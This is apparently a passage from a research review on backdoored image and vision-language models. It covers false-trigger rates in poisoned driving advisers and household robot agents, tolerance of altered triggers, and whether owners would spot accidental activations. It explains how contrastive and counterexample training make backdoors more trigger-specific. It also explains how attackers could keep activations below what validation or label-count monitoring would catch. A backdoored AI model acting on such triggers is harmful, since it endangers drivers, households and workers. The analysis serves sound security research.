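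| Balloon | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Football | 1.1% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Rose | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Fire hydrant | 0.9% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The range, 0.0 to 3.7%, is close to the one *CIS-BA* reported for people beside umbrellas. But a car drives on ordinary streets all the time and passes people beside umbrellas only occasionally, so the same percentage would mean far more accidental activations here.

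Ni and colleagues give no rates for clean models. A clean model might well advise sudden braking when somebody steps into the road, but it should rarely advise sudden acceleration. MiniGPT-4's results fit this pattern, with rates of 2.3 to 3.5% for braking and at most 0.3% for acceleration. Much of its braking advice may therefore be unrelated to the backdoor. LLaVA-1.5 averaged about 1.5% for both, and its acceleration errors are harder to explain without the backdoor.

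### Whether the street photographs contained real cones

Ni and colleagues do not say whether they removed test photographs that contain traffic cones. Cones appear in about a quarter of the images in a companion collection, and a real cone can set off the backdoor. LLaVA-1.5 gave the attacker's advice at least 65% of the time on photographs of real cones, footballs and balloons.

LLaVA-1.5's braking rate on the test photographs was 3.7%. Even if cones caused every error, at most about 41 of the photographs could have shown a cone as prominent as the edited ones. If a quarter of them had, the rate would have been about 22%. MiniGPT-4's acceleration backdoor fired on 67% of the edited cones but on none of the 1,000 unedited photographs. If just five of those photographs had shown prominent cones, the chance of no activations would have been less than 1%. Either the test set contained almost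 no prominent cones, or MiniGPT-4 had learned to respond to some effect of the editing that real cones lack.

The training photographs may also have helped the attacker by making accidental activation less likely. If a quarter of the 3,000 originals contained real cones, about 750 photographs served as counterexamples, and most of their cones were probably small and far away. The model could then have learned to ignore a distant row of cones at roadworks while still responding to a large one in its lane.

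If Ni and colleagues left cones in the test photographs, their false attack rate is more useful than a strictly trigger-free one. A representative sample of street photographs contains triggers, lookalikes and scenes with neither in their natural proportions, so the rate estimates the whole sum p1·a1 + p2·a2 + p3·a3. If they removed the cones, the rate omits accidents caused by the exact trigger, which could be most of the total because cones are so common.

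The rate could also be too low because successive nuScenes images are half a second apart. Unless the researchers kept whole scenes separate, some test photographs may have near-copies among the counterexamples.

### What the counterexamples cost

Ni and colleagues also trained models without the original photographs, and these gave the attacker's advice on 96 to 100% of unedited images. When the trigger was a football and the advice was to brake suddenly, adding the originals to the training data cut the false attack rate from 100% to 1.1%, but it also lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 70.5%.

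A model that always advises braking will score 100% on photographs of footballs without having learned anything about footballs. The large drop in score that came with greater specificity therefore doesn't mean the attacker lost a working backdoor.

A fairer comparison is with a third version, which was also trained on the original photographs but used one fixed sentence as the attacker's answer. With a football as the trigger and braking as the target behavior, its attack success rate was 95.0% and its false attack rate was 64.7%, so counterexamples alone were not enough to make this backdoor specific to its trigger. Ni and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the sentence and repeated it regardless of what was in view.

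Some of that 95.0% comes from photographs that would have set off the backdoor without a football. If those photographs still set it off once the football is there, the share of the others on which the football makes the difference is

corrected success = (attack success rate − false attack rate) / (1 − false attack rate)

This gives 86% for the fixed sentence and 70% for the more specific backdoor. The corrected loss is between 10 and 20 points for the other three combinations Ni and colleagues tested (the football with acceleration, and the balloon with either instruction). A trade-off remains, but it is about half the size of the uncorrected fall from 100% to 70.5%.

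### Graffiti and a translated question

Some of the lowest published false positive rates come from a two-part trigger. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combined graffiti on a building with a driving question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. Averaged over three amounts of poisoned data, the smaller of their two models had a false positive rate of 0.19% and an attack success rate of 87%, while the larger had rates of 0.00% and 90%.

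The graffiti contributes little to the low false positive rates. When graffiti alone was the trigger, the average attack success rate was 30% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one, and the false positive rates rose to 0.86% and 2.05%. When the translated question alone was the trigger, attack success was 85% and 95%, and the false positive rates were 0.36% and 0.00%. The low rates therefore mostly reflect how easily a model can tell English from Chinese, since an English question cannot meet the attacker's condition with or without graffiti.

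In one of the graffiti-only tests, the larger model gave the attacker's answer on 6.15% of clean samples and 5% of samples with the trigger. It had not learned to respond to graffiti, so these false positives came from the poisoned training and not from a working backdoor.

The smaller model's rates are consistent with tests of 180 to 195 clean samples each. If the tests were that size, the 0.19% average comes from one wrong answer in about 565. The larger model's results are harder to interpret because they include a 0.01% rate for a rival attack, and measuring a rate that low would take thousands of samples.

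Wang and colleagues define the false positive rate on clean samples, so it doesn't cover a Chinese question about a street without graffiti, which contains only half of the trigger. A Chinese-speaking driver would include that half in every question, and the other half, graffiti, is on many city walls.

### Paired scenes with and without a knife

Zhan and colleagues made their backdoors both more specific and more successful. They worked with simulated household robots, which receive a task, look at the room through their own camera and choose one action at a time. In the VAB-OmniGibson simulator, the trigger is a kitchen knife, which the attacker wants the robot to put on the sofa. In the EB-ALFRED simulator, the trigger is a vase, which the attacker wants the robot to drop on the floor.

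The model is first trained on a mix of recordings of robots doing ordinary tasks and robots carrying out the attack. The second stage, contrastive training, uses pairs of scenes that differ only in the trigger. To make a pair, the researchers find the moment in an attack recording when the knife first comes into view, then replay the same actions in the same room without the knife. This gives them a second picture with an identical history. The model learns to prefer the attacker's action when the knife is in the picture and the ordinary action when it isn't.

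To see why this helps, let s1 be the log-odds of the attacker's action over the ordinary one when the knife is in view, and s0 the same quantity when it is absent. Leaving out scaling factors and the terms that keep the model close to its earlier behavior, the loss for a pair is

loss = log(1 + e^(−s1)) + log(1 + e^(s0))

A general tendency to attack raises both s1 and s0, which makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The model can make both terms small only by raising s1 and lowering s0. The room, the task and the robot's earlier actions are the same in both pictures, so the model has to rely on the knife to tell them apart.

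In EB-ALFRED, the first-stage attack recordings came from 12 scenes and the ordinary ones from 41, so a model could partly fit them by associating the attack with certain rooms rather than with the vase. Such a model would sometimes attack in those rooms when there was no vase.

After the first stage alone, the false-triggering rates for the four combinations of model and simulator were 7.0%, 22.5%, 50.0% and 81.3%. Contrastive training reduced all four to zero, while success rates for attacks and ordinary tasks rose.

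| Model and simulator | Attack success, first stage only | Attack success, both stages | Ordinary tasks, first stage only | Ordinary tasks, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, VAB-OmniGibson | 47.6% | 77.9% | 10% | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL, EB-ALFRED | 40.2% | 59.2% | 17% | 34% |
| InternVL3, VAB-OmniGibson | 46.5% | 74.1% | 11% | 23% |
| InternVL3, EB-ALFRED | 69.0% | 80.8% | 16% | 26% |

### Why the robots showed no trade-off

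Pairing alone can't explain the difference from BadVLMDriver, because Ni and colleagues also paired each edited photograph with its original. The two studies had different baselines. Without counterexamples, the driving model always gave the attacker's advice, so its attack success rate could only fall. The robots had already trained on ordinary recordings and completed the attack in 40 to 69% of runs, so their rate could still rise.

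The studies also define success differently. A driving model succeeds by writing one instruction, so a model that always fires gets a perfect success score. A robot has to carry out a plan that takes nine steps on average, and firing too early can spoil it. After the first stage of training, the robot using InternVL3 in EB-ALFRED started the attack in 81% of runs without a vase but completed it in only 69% of runs with one. Acting on a vase that isn't there may use up steps the robot needs for a real one. False activations also interrupt ordinary tasks, and Zhan and colleagues say the robots did better at those tasks after contrastive training mainly because they had fewer false activations.

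The loss functions also differ. BadVLMDriver's loss scores the answer to each photograph separately, while contrastive training compares two possible actions for the same picture. Comparing actions may help the model tell pictures with the trigger from those without it, but neither study tried both losses on the same task. Contrastive training is also a second stage, and the extra training could account for some of the gain.

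Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanWorld*, likewise found that making a backdoor more specific to its trigger need not weaken the attack. They used a magenta ball as the trigger to attack simulated robots that use a world model, a network that predicts the results of possible actions so that the robot can compare them before it moves. On one task, they added a training term to keep the robot's behavior normal when no ball had appeared. The backdoored robot's score without the ball rose from 600 to 663, close to the clean robot's 679, and the ball still cut the score by about half. Each score averages only ten runs.

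### The householder's own knife

The main weakness of the robot results is that they leave out accidents caused by a real trigger object. Zhan and colleagues count a false triggering only if the robot starts the attack without having seen the trigger object at any point in the run, and they measure it in scenes that don't contain the object. If a householder leaves a bread knife on the counter and the robot carries it to the sofa, they would not count that as a false triggering.

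Other results from the same study suggest such accidents would be common. Zhan and colleagues put knives in places where the training scenes never had them, including bathrooms, gardens, supermarkets, garages and hallways. Across five scenes and 27 tasks, the backdoor fired 92.3% of the time. The vase backdoor also fired in examples where only part of a vase was visible, and in rooms with several vases of different designs. These backdoors evidently respond to a kind of object, so a family's own knife or vase should trigger them about as well as one the attacker brought.

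If a robot does 20 tasks a day and sees a knife during five of them, an activation rate of 92.3% would cause about 4.6 accidental attacks a day. Even if the robot also attacked in 3% of the 15 tasks without a knife, that would add only 0.45 attacks a day, and the published false-triggering rate covers only those tasks.

Some attackers would welcome accidental activation. Zhan and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes the model for anyone to download. The attacker may not know whose home the robot is in, let alone be able to leave a knife there, and so depends on householders to supply the trigger.

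### What a count of zero can rule out

Zhan and colleagues describe their false-triggering rates after contrastive training as "near-zero", which is safer than zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false triggering in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 runs, the limit is just under 3%. At that rate, a robot that does 20 tasks a day could still attack without cause about every other day.

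The number of runs is uncertain. Each simulator has 100 trigger-free test scenarios, but neither 22.5% nor 81.3% of 100 is a whole number. Both rates would fit 80 runs, with 18 and 65 false triggerings, so the researchers may have excluded some runs. With 80 runs, the limit rises to 3.7%. The 22.5% could also be 9 out of 40, which would make the limit 7.2%.

Many of the runs also share a room, because the 100 scenarios in VAB-OmniGibson use only 18 scenes. If false triggering depends mostly on the scene, as it would for a model that had linked the attack to certain rooms, the test is closer to 18 independent observations than to 100, and the upper limit on the false-trigger rate is about 15%.

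However, each run contains many decisions. Ordinary runs in the training data averaged about 10 decisions in EB-ALFRED and 23 in VAB-OmniGibson. If the test runs were similar, 100 of them would contain 1,000 to 2,300 decisions without an error. If those decisions were also independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.1 to 0.3% per decision. Rates per run and rates per image are therefore comparable only after conversion. For InternVL3 in EB-ALFRED, the false-triggering rate of 81.3% per run corresponds to about 16% per decision.

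### From a percentage to errors per hour

A driving model makes far more decisions than a household robot. Ni and colleagues highlight a false attack rate of 0.3% for their balloon trigger. If a car asks the model for advice once a second, the expected number of false attacks is

3,600 × 0.003 ≈ 11 an hour

If the frames were independent, a 0.3% rate would mean one false activation every five or six minutes. That rate is also among the lower ones for LLaVA-1.5. Ni and colleagues cite it next to their results for sudden acceleration, but their main table gives 1.1% for that instruction, which would mean about 40 false activations an hour. The rate for the cone trigger and the braking instruction is 3.7%, which would mean 133 an hour.

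As in the filmed tests, consecutive frames are not independent, so the same number of bad answers would come in fewer and longer episodes.

MiniGPT-4's false attack rates were 0.0%, but zero errors in 1,000 photographs still leaves true rates of up to 0.3% plausible. At one image per second, that would be about 11 false attacks an hour. To show that a backdoor fires less than once an hour at that speed, researchers would need to test about 10,800 independent images without an error.

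### Robot studies from 2026

The models in these tests are old. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 date from 2023 and Qwen2-VL from 2024, and the graffiti study used versions of T5, a language model from 2019. Zhan and colleagues attacked one larger commercial model, GPT-4o, but OpenAI's training service did not support the contrastive stage for images, so their zeros apply only to models with seven or eight billion parameters. Newer models recognize objects more reliably, so there would probably be fewer attacks in empty rooms and more when a real knife is in view.

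Few robot studies from 2026 report a false-trigger rate. *StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) used a newer model, Qwen3-VL, to plan routes for a simulated four-legged robot. The trigger is the pattern of foot pressure produced when the robot crosses a patch of small stones, and it makes the robot head for an object that stands in for a person. Although this trigger isn't an image, the test separates kinds of accidental activation that the image studies mix or omit.

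| Situation | Samples | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walking | 80 | 1 (1.25%) |
| Similar pressure from stops, collisions or rubbing against a wall | 80 | 6 (7.5%) |
| Patch of stones | 80 | 61 (76.25%) |

The backdoor activated on six of 80 lookalike samples and one of 80 trigger-free samples, a difference that could be chance. The lookalike rate was this low only after training that drew on 1,311 counterexamples and 124 real examples of the trigger, some of which the researchers repeated or left out to balance the data.

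Zhang and colleagues argue that a robot crossing the stones would attack more than 76% of the time, because it consults the planner repeatedly and each consultation could activate the backdoor. Repeated consultations would also make false attacks more likely. At a 7.5% error rate per consultation, a robot that consulted the planner ten times during a long scrape along a wall would falsely attack at least once 54% of the time, if the consultations were independent. The test also has the same gap as the knife test, because it includes no ordinary gravel, which could produce an exact-trigger accident whenever the robot went outdoors.

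*TrojanWorld* defines a false-trigger rate on decisions made without the trigger and uses a criterion of 0.05%. Robots can make many decisions a second, and at 20 a second this rate would allow 36 false activations an hour. The effects of a false activation could also continue after its cause is gone, because the attack trains the robot to continue the attacker's action after the trigger ball has disappeared. In one simulated task, the robot continued in almost the same direction for the rest of the run.

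The two studies with real robot arms report only how often the robot completes its task when the trigger is absent. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a blue cup as the trigger for an arm controlled by π0.5, a recent model that turns images and instructions directly into movements. Without the cup, the backdoored arm succeeded in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for a clean arm. Some of the tasks happened to involve objects that partly resembled the trigger, a yellow cup or a blue bowl. The yellow cup did no obvious harm, since both arms succeeded in 70% of the trials that used it. But we can't tell whether any of the backdoored arm's 32 failures were false activations, because the paper doesn't report how the arm failed.

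In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial arms using triggers they describe as common objects in industrial workspaces. Without the trigger, the arms completed 8 to 10 of every 10 runs. Even if none of the failures was a false activation, a false activation rate of up to 26% would still be plausible after ten runs. The researchers also did not test the most likely accident, in which a worker leaves the same kind of object as the trigger on the bench.

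In *FlowHijack* (2026), the trigger can be the state of an object, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. The attacker searches ordinary recordings for moments when the object is already in that state and poisons those. The attack therefore requires a trigger that already occurs in ordinary use, and a householder who opens a drawer will reproduce it.

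## Experiments that alter the trigger

The driving and robot tests count how often a backdoor fires when its trigger is absent. Researchers can also measure specificity by changing the trigger's position, color, size or strength a little at a time and checking whether the backdoor still fires. The more the trigger can change before the backdoor stops firing, the more everyday things can resemble it closely enough to set the backdoor off.

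### Moving and recoloring a small square

In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Li, Zhai and colleagues planted backdoors in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs 32 pixels wide. The trigger was a three-pixel-wide black and gray square in the bottom right corner. Moving it by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%.

They also changed the gray. Darkening it, which brought it closer to the black, sharply reduced the attack's success, but lightening it had almost no effect. No single number therefore describes the backdoor's specificity. *BELT*, a 2024 study of how exclusively backdoors respond to their triggers, found that common patch attacks had very low exclusivity.

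*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, adds tests that shift the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of the whole picture. Three attacks still succeeded 92.6% to 100% of the time. However, the main trigger in these tests was a black and white square, which has no hue or saturation to change, so the results provide little evidence about whether a backdoor triggered by a blue shirt would also fire on a green one.

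Random noise had even less effect on the trigger. The heaviest noise reduced one network's clean accuracy to 36.4%, yet its backdoor still fired on every triggered image. Noisy images from a poor camera might therefore activate the backdoor reliably even when the model misclassifies most clean images.

### Why varied training widens the target

An attacker can make the trigger less sensitive to position by varying where it appears during training. Li and colleagues randomly mirrored the poisoned pictures, shrank them by up to four pixels and placed them at random within a black border.

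| Change to the test picture | Success, fixed trigger in training | Success, varied trigger in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Mirrored | 1.1% | 100% |
| Shrunk by two pixels and moved | 22.7% | 100% |
| Shrunk by four pixels and moved | 1.6% | 100% |

These figures are for one of the two networks, and the other gave similar results. The tolerance did not extend much beyond what the training had covered. When Li and colleagues shrank the test pictures by more than four pixels, success fell steeply.

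The varied version also worked on printed pictures photographed from near and far, where the fixed version failed. It even worked on printed pictures unlike anything in CIFAR-10, probably because the model had learned to mostly ignore the rest of the image. At the office door, the backdoor would then work on strangers as well as on the people in the training photographs.

The same tolerance admits more innocent images. Let q be the chance that an ordinary picture contains something close enough to the trigger at one particular place and size. If the backdoor accepts K placements, then

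chance of an accidental match ≤ K × q

A picture shrunk by four pixels fits into its frame in 25 ways, and mirroring doubles that to 50. For a designed pixel pattern, q is so small that multiplying it by 50 hardly matters. If q were one in 1,000, as it might be for a dark shape resembling sunglasses, the limit would rise from 0.1% to 5%. The actual chance would be lower, because one dark shape can match several overlapping placements. Li and colleagues did not measure how often clean pictures set off either version, so the size of the increase is unknown.

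Varying the poisoned pictures can also create an unintended trigger. Li and colleagues recognized that if only the poisoned pictures had black borders, the model could learn to respond to the borders, so they also transformed the correctly labeled pictures when they tested the varied attacks. An attacker who blurs only the photographs with sunglasses, to prepare for a badly focused camera, runs the same risk. Someone without sunglasses might then set off the backdoor by walking past the lock quickly enough to blur the image.

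Planting a backdoor with varied triggers also takes more poisoned pictures. One of the three attacks used far fewer poisoned pictures than the others, and in one network its success rate on unaltered triggers fell from 95.6% to 86.0% when the triggers were varied during training.

### Faint triggers and strong ones

The effect of darkening and lightening the gray square is fairly general. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model at each of several trigger strengths and tested every model at every strength. Strength could mean a patch's opacity or size, or the amount of distortion in an image. The table gives some of their results for a white square on CIFAR-10, where success by chance is about 10%.

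| Opacity in training | Tested at 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89.0% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 60% | 11.1% | 43.4% | 91.3% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 100% | 9.9% | 10.3% | 15.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 100.0% |

Each model behaves as if it had a threshold somewhat below the trigger strength used in training. Any square above the threshold activates the backdoor, even one much stronger than those used in training. These results agree with the analysis of linear models by Flynn and colleagues, which predicted that training on a very strong trigger would make a model less sensitive to weaker ones.

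Across these tests, models lost less than two points of clean accuracy, but those trained on fainter triggers generally lost more than those trained on stronger ones. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that strong triggers are easier to learn and so interfere less with the ordinary task. Some of the extra loss could also come from test images that happen to resemble a faint trigger and activate the backdoor.

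If the pattern holds for worn objects, an attacker who trains on lightly tinted glasses would get a backdoor that also fires on darker lenses of the same shape. Training on strong and faint triggers together can make the backdoor more reliable. On CIFAR-10, this raised the lowest success rate across the tested trigger strengths from 10.6% to 92.8%. It presumably also makes it easier for innocent images to activate the backdoor.

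Size follows the rule less well than opacity. On face photographs, a model trained with a flower-shaped patch 8 pixels wide still responded to a 10-pixel flower 99.5% of the time, but to a 12-pixel one only 37% of the time. Lin and colleagues explain that a larger patch may overlap too little with the original to count as a stronger version of it. Likewise, a model that responds to sunglasses close to the camera may not respond to the same pair farther away unless the attacker trained it on both.

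The researchers repeated the test with real stickers, and with translucent pink plastic sheets in place of patterns blended over the whole image. These physical triggers worked less often than digital ones, but larger stickers and more opaque sheets still worked where smaller and clearer ones failed. Of the triggers in these experiments, the sheets are the most similar to an everyday color trigger, such as pink light from a shop sign.

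A weak response to an altered trigger can also mean that the model never learned the trigger well. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained about 11,000 models to compare trigger sizes, positions and colors, using the same trigger in training and testing. In one comparison, enlarging a square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate from 40% to over 90%. Black squares in the corners of handwritten digit images worked poorly because those corners are usually black already, as m/(m + c) predicts. Success also depended on position, so the networks were using the trigger's absolute position in the image. That may explain why moving the small square by a few pixels mattered so much.

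### The region that a trigger leads to

These thresholds are easier to understand given how an image classifier works. Its earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer uses only those numbers to score each label.

Each list of features can be pictured as a point on a map. Photographs of the same person form a cluster, and the last layer sets the borders between clusters. In a backdoored lock, the sunglasses move the point for almost any face in roughly the same direction, into the director's region. The lock's decision depends only on where the point lands, so a different object that moves it far enough in that direction has the same effect.

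Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested this account with digital triggers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They averaged the features of clean pictures, did the same for those pictures with the trigger added, and took the difference between the two averages as the backdoor's direction. Then they shifted the features of 100 clean pictures along this direction in steps, without changing the pictures. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% at the start to 90% after six tenths of the full shift and nearly 100% at the end.

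A lookalike therefore doesn't have to reproduce the trigger's whole effect. Its influence could be written as

share of the shift = movement caused by the lookalike / movement caused by the trigger

with both movements measured along the backdoor's direction. In this network, a share of 0.6 would usually be enough. Individual pictures varied most between about 0.3 and 0.7, so the same pair of glasses might set off the backdoor on one face and not on another. The gradual rise also resembles the boundary errors in the umbrella videos.

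### Different patterns with the same effect

If a backdoor activates whenever an image's features fall in a certain region, patterns other than the original trigger should activate it too. Abad and colleagues searched for small pixel changes that would produce the target label while moving the image's features in the backdoor's direction. They call these patterns alternative triggers. Across three image datasets, two networks and four attacks, the patterns produced the target label 63 to 100% of the time, although they looked nothing like the original triggers.

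The success rates alone are limited evidence for a shared region, because small, calculated changes to an image, known as adversarial examples, can also push networks without a backdoor toward a chosen label. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers had no effect on clean models, but they report no search for alternative triggers on those models. In one typical case, an ordinary adversarial search that ignored the backdoor's direction succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the guided search. The better evidence for a shared region is that the guided patterns moved the features more closely along the backdoor's direction than the ordinary ones did.

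A search that accepted any wrong label usually found one, but the target label was among the least common outcomes. For one attack, only about 1% of the results had the target label, compared with the 11% that an even spread over the nine wrong labels would have given. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor region is not close to most images.

Without a trigger, an image that is misclassified for some unrelated reason will seldom be assigned to the attacker's target class. Random disturbances are even less likely than a deliberate search to produce that class. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and a random change to all of them has only about 1/√3,072 of its length, or 1.8%, in any one chosen direction. If the network responded roughly linearly, random noise would have to be about 55 times as large as a change in the best direction to have the same effect.

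Unlike random noise, a courier's glasses resemble the trigger in shape and position, so a much larger share of their effect may lie in the backdoor's direction.

### Variants of a single trained trigger

In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing lookalikes. They trained models with one faint pattern spread over the whole image, then tested them with variants of the pattern absent from training. Most variants came from a limited family of wave-like changes to the original pattern. The following results are for CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned.

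| Trigger in the test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The trained pattern | 99.5% |
| Variants from a generator trained to match its features | 97.1% |
| Random variants from the family, kept only if their features were close | 93.5% |
| Random variants from the family, unfiltered | 75.0% |
| Variants from outside the family | 10.1% (chance) |

The unfiltered variants are the most relevant to accidents because nobody selected them for their effect. Three quarters of the attempts with them succeeded, although the rate varied widely between variants. The backdoor did not respond to triggers outside the family, so it does not respond to every trigger unseen in training.

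Feng and colleagues also give a condition under which a variant must work. Let γ be the target label's lead in score over its nearest rival at the center of the trained trigger's features. Let L be the most that any score can change per unit of distance. At a distance ρ from the center, the target's score has fallen by at most Lρ and a rival's has risen by at most Lρ. The target label therefore keeps its lead whenever

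ρ < γ / (2L)

The condition does not depend on what the variant looks like or who made it. If an attacker increases γ so that sunglasses still activate the backdoor when seen from the side, the permitted distance also grows for the courier's glasses. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so images farther away may also activate the backdoor. The TrojAI analysis of tolerant triggers describes a similar widening in terms of probabilities.

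The 75% figure is probably higher than an ordinary backdoor would reach. Feng and colleagues designed the trained pattern to leave a wide margin around it, and most of the other attacks they tested lost more of their success when the trigger changed. The family was also built around the trigger rather than chosen at random.

### From pixel patterns to sunglasses

The searches prove that triggers the attacker never chose can activate a backdoor. But each of these triggers is calculated for one picture and one model, and real objects in natural light would almost never reproduce it, so the searches don't show that a camera would ever record one.

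A backdoor triggered by an everyday object can fire by accident when the network gives another object similar features. A network trained to recognize objects has to give similar features to mugs of different colors to label them all as mugs. The features of one pair of sunglasses are therefore likely to be close to those of other eyewear, which people do wear in front of cameras. Ordinary scenes contain few things whose features are that close to those of a small pixel square. Tests that alter pixel patterns may thus understate how often an object trigger fires by accident, even when they show that the backdoor still fires after large changes to the pattern.

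However, similar features alone are not enough to set off a backdoor. In the accessory study, other sunglasses reliably set off the backdoor only in the models trained without eyeglass wearers. The attack left the networks' earlier layers unchanged, so the glasses had the same features in both groups of models, but the final layers placed the decision boundary differently. Predicting accidents from a lookalike's distance to the trigger therefore also requires knowing which counterexamples the model was trained on.

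## Evidence on whether operators would notice

Attackers want to avoid accidental activations partly because each one might reveal the backdoor to the model's owner. That can only happen if the owner notices the activation, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

### Suspicious owners and unchanged test scores

Wenger and colleagues think that false positives could make the model's owner suspicious, perhaps as early as training or validation, and that the owner would then try to find and remove the backdoor. They reached this view after measuring how often hats and headbands set off their bandana backdoor, but they report no test with an owner who didn't know about the attack.

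By contrast, *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the blue T-shirt study, argues that an owner cannot find the backdoor just by checking the model on a validation set. As evidence, it reports a standard score out of 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how often its boxes are right. YOLO-V3 scored 86.19 without the backdoor and 86.14 with it, while YOLO-V4's score rose from 85.15 to 86.29.

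Checking the scores for each kind of object separately would have misled an owner into investigating potted plants first. With the backdoor, CenterNet's score for potted plants fell by 4.7 points and YOLO-V4's score for cows rose by 5.5, while none of the four detectors' scores for people changed by more than 1.2.

The two positions concern different images, so they conflict less than they seem to. Ma and colleagues are right about a validation set in which almost nobody wears anything like the trigger. Errors do appear, as Wenger and colleagues say, once the model is given photographs of people wearing things that resemble the trigger. But their clean test photographs would not have revealed these errors, since two of their three bandana models scored 100% on those photographs.

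In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (2021), Yang, Lin and colleagues planted a backdoor in a text model that classifies film reviews. The trigger was a long sentence about seeing the film with friends at a cinema. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 93.46% to 93.41%, but the opening words alone, "I have watched this movie with my friends", activated the backdoor 94% of the time, almost as often as the full sentence. Across five datasets, fragments of the trigger sentences activated such backdoors 55 to 99% of the time on average. A new attack method that included training with counterexamples reduced this to 4 to 10%. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary users would unintentionally activate the backdoors that respond to fragments, and so expose them, but the researchers inserted the fragments into test reviews themselves and did not observe any users.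 Activation rates on ordinary text can be far lower. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors in language models activated on 0.8 to 1.2% of 5,000 general queries when the trigger was one word, and on 0.1 to 0.3% when it was longer.

A general web search finds no documented case of accidental activations exposing a planted backdoor in a working image model, but it can easily miss entries in incident databases and local news. Even a thorough search that found nothing would be hard to interpret, because such backdoors may be rare, owners may overlook them, or companies may fix them without telling anyone.

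### One activation in a thousand images

A backdoor can fire during validation without anyone noticing. Suppose the trigger appears in 0.1% of images and the backdoor fires on 95% of those. The chance that it fires at least once on a validation set of 1,000 images is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.95)^1,000 ≈ 61%

If a model is normally 95% accurate, its owner expects about 50 errors in a set of 1,000 images. That count usually varies by about seven either way, so one more error from an accidental activation would be well within the normal range.

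Lookalikes and trigger-free images add to the number of accidental activations. In the earlier camera-network example, the backdoor fires 593 times a day on 100,000 images, so a representative sample of 1,000 would contain about six activations. Activations at this rate lower accuracy by up to 0.59 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level, the owner would need about 11,000 labeled images and would have to know a clean model's exact accuracy. If the owner had to measure that accuracy too, each model would need its own sample of about 22,000 images.

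The owner can learn more from the same 1,000 images by sorting the errors by the label the model gave. With 100 possible labels and 50 ordinary errors spread evenly, each label would wrongly receive about half an image on average. The target label would receive six more. In a clean model, the chance that any label wrongly receives six or more images is about 0.15%.

Real errors are spread unevenly because some people look alike and some labels are vague, so six errors under one label would be less surprising than this figure implies. The method would still have worked on the failed earring backdoor, because most of its errors on ordinary photographs went to the target label. But the method depends on the validation set containing images that activate the backdoor. Without eyewear in the set, only about one of the six activations would remain.

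### Counting labels in daily use

Once the model is in use, the owner usually doesn't know the correct label for each image but can count how often the model gives each one. With K equally common labels and a backdoor that fires on a share r of all images, the number of images with the target label is multiplied by

1 + r(K − 1)

The table applies this to the 593 activations a day. The increase is slightly smaller than 593 because the target label is correct for a few of those images.

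| Possible labels | Target label, clean model | Target label, backdoored model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 a day | 10,534 a day | 5% |
| 100 | 1,000 a day | 1,587 a day | 59% |
| 1,000 | 100 a day | 692 a day | 592% |

With 100 labels, accuracy falls by about half a percentage point while the count for one label rises by more than 50%. If the images were independent, that count would typically vary by about 32 from day to day, so a rise of 587 would stand out immediately. Real counts vary more because people return to the same camera, but the rise would still be easy to see even if the typical variation were 100.

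However, the owner sees a rise only if a clean model was in use before. If the backdoor was there from the first day, the count has always been about 1,590 and looks normal, so the owner needs another source for the expected number, such as a staff calendar. Errors are easy to notice at an office door if the system records the director arriving five times before ten o'clock, but a traffic camera's count of 1,590 speed-limit signs is not obviously wrong. An attacker can also make the relative increase smaller by choosing a label that is already common.

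A model can also assign an unusually high number of pictures to one label without having a backdoor. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) gave image classifiers pictures of things that none of their labels covered. Even clean models assigned far more of these pictures to some labels than to others. Many of the backdoored models tended to assign unfamiliar pictures in general to the target label, as well as the ones chosen by the attacker. This raises the target label's count further, but an owner would have trouble distinguishing it from a label that receives many unfamiliar pictures without a backdoor.

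Label counts are a poor check for the T-shirt backdoor because it makes a detector miss a person, which doesn't raise the count for any label. The number of people detected would fall by a small percentage, and the owner could easily assume that fewer people were there that day.

### Who would complain

Users see some errors that no statistic would reveal, but they report an error only if they recognize it and have a reason to report it. If a face-recognition lock mistakes a bookkeeper for the director, the door opens as usual and the bookkeeper sees nothing wrong, whereas someone who was locked out would complain at once. This helps an attacker who wants access, because accidental activations of the backdoor let people in.

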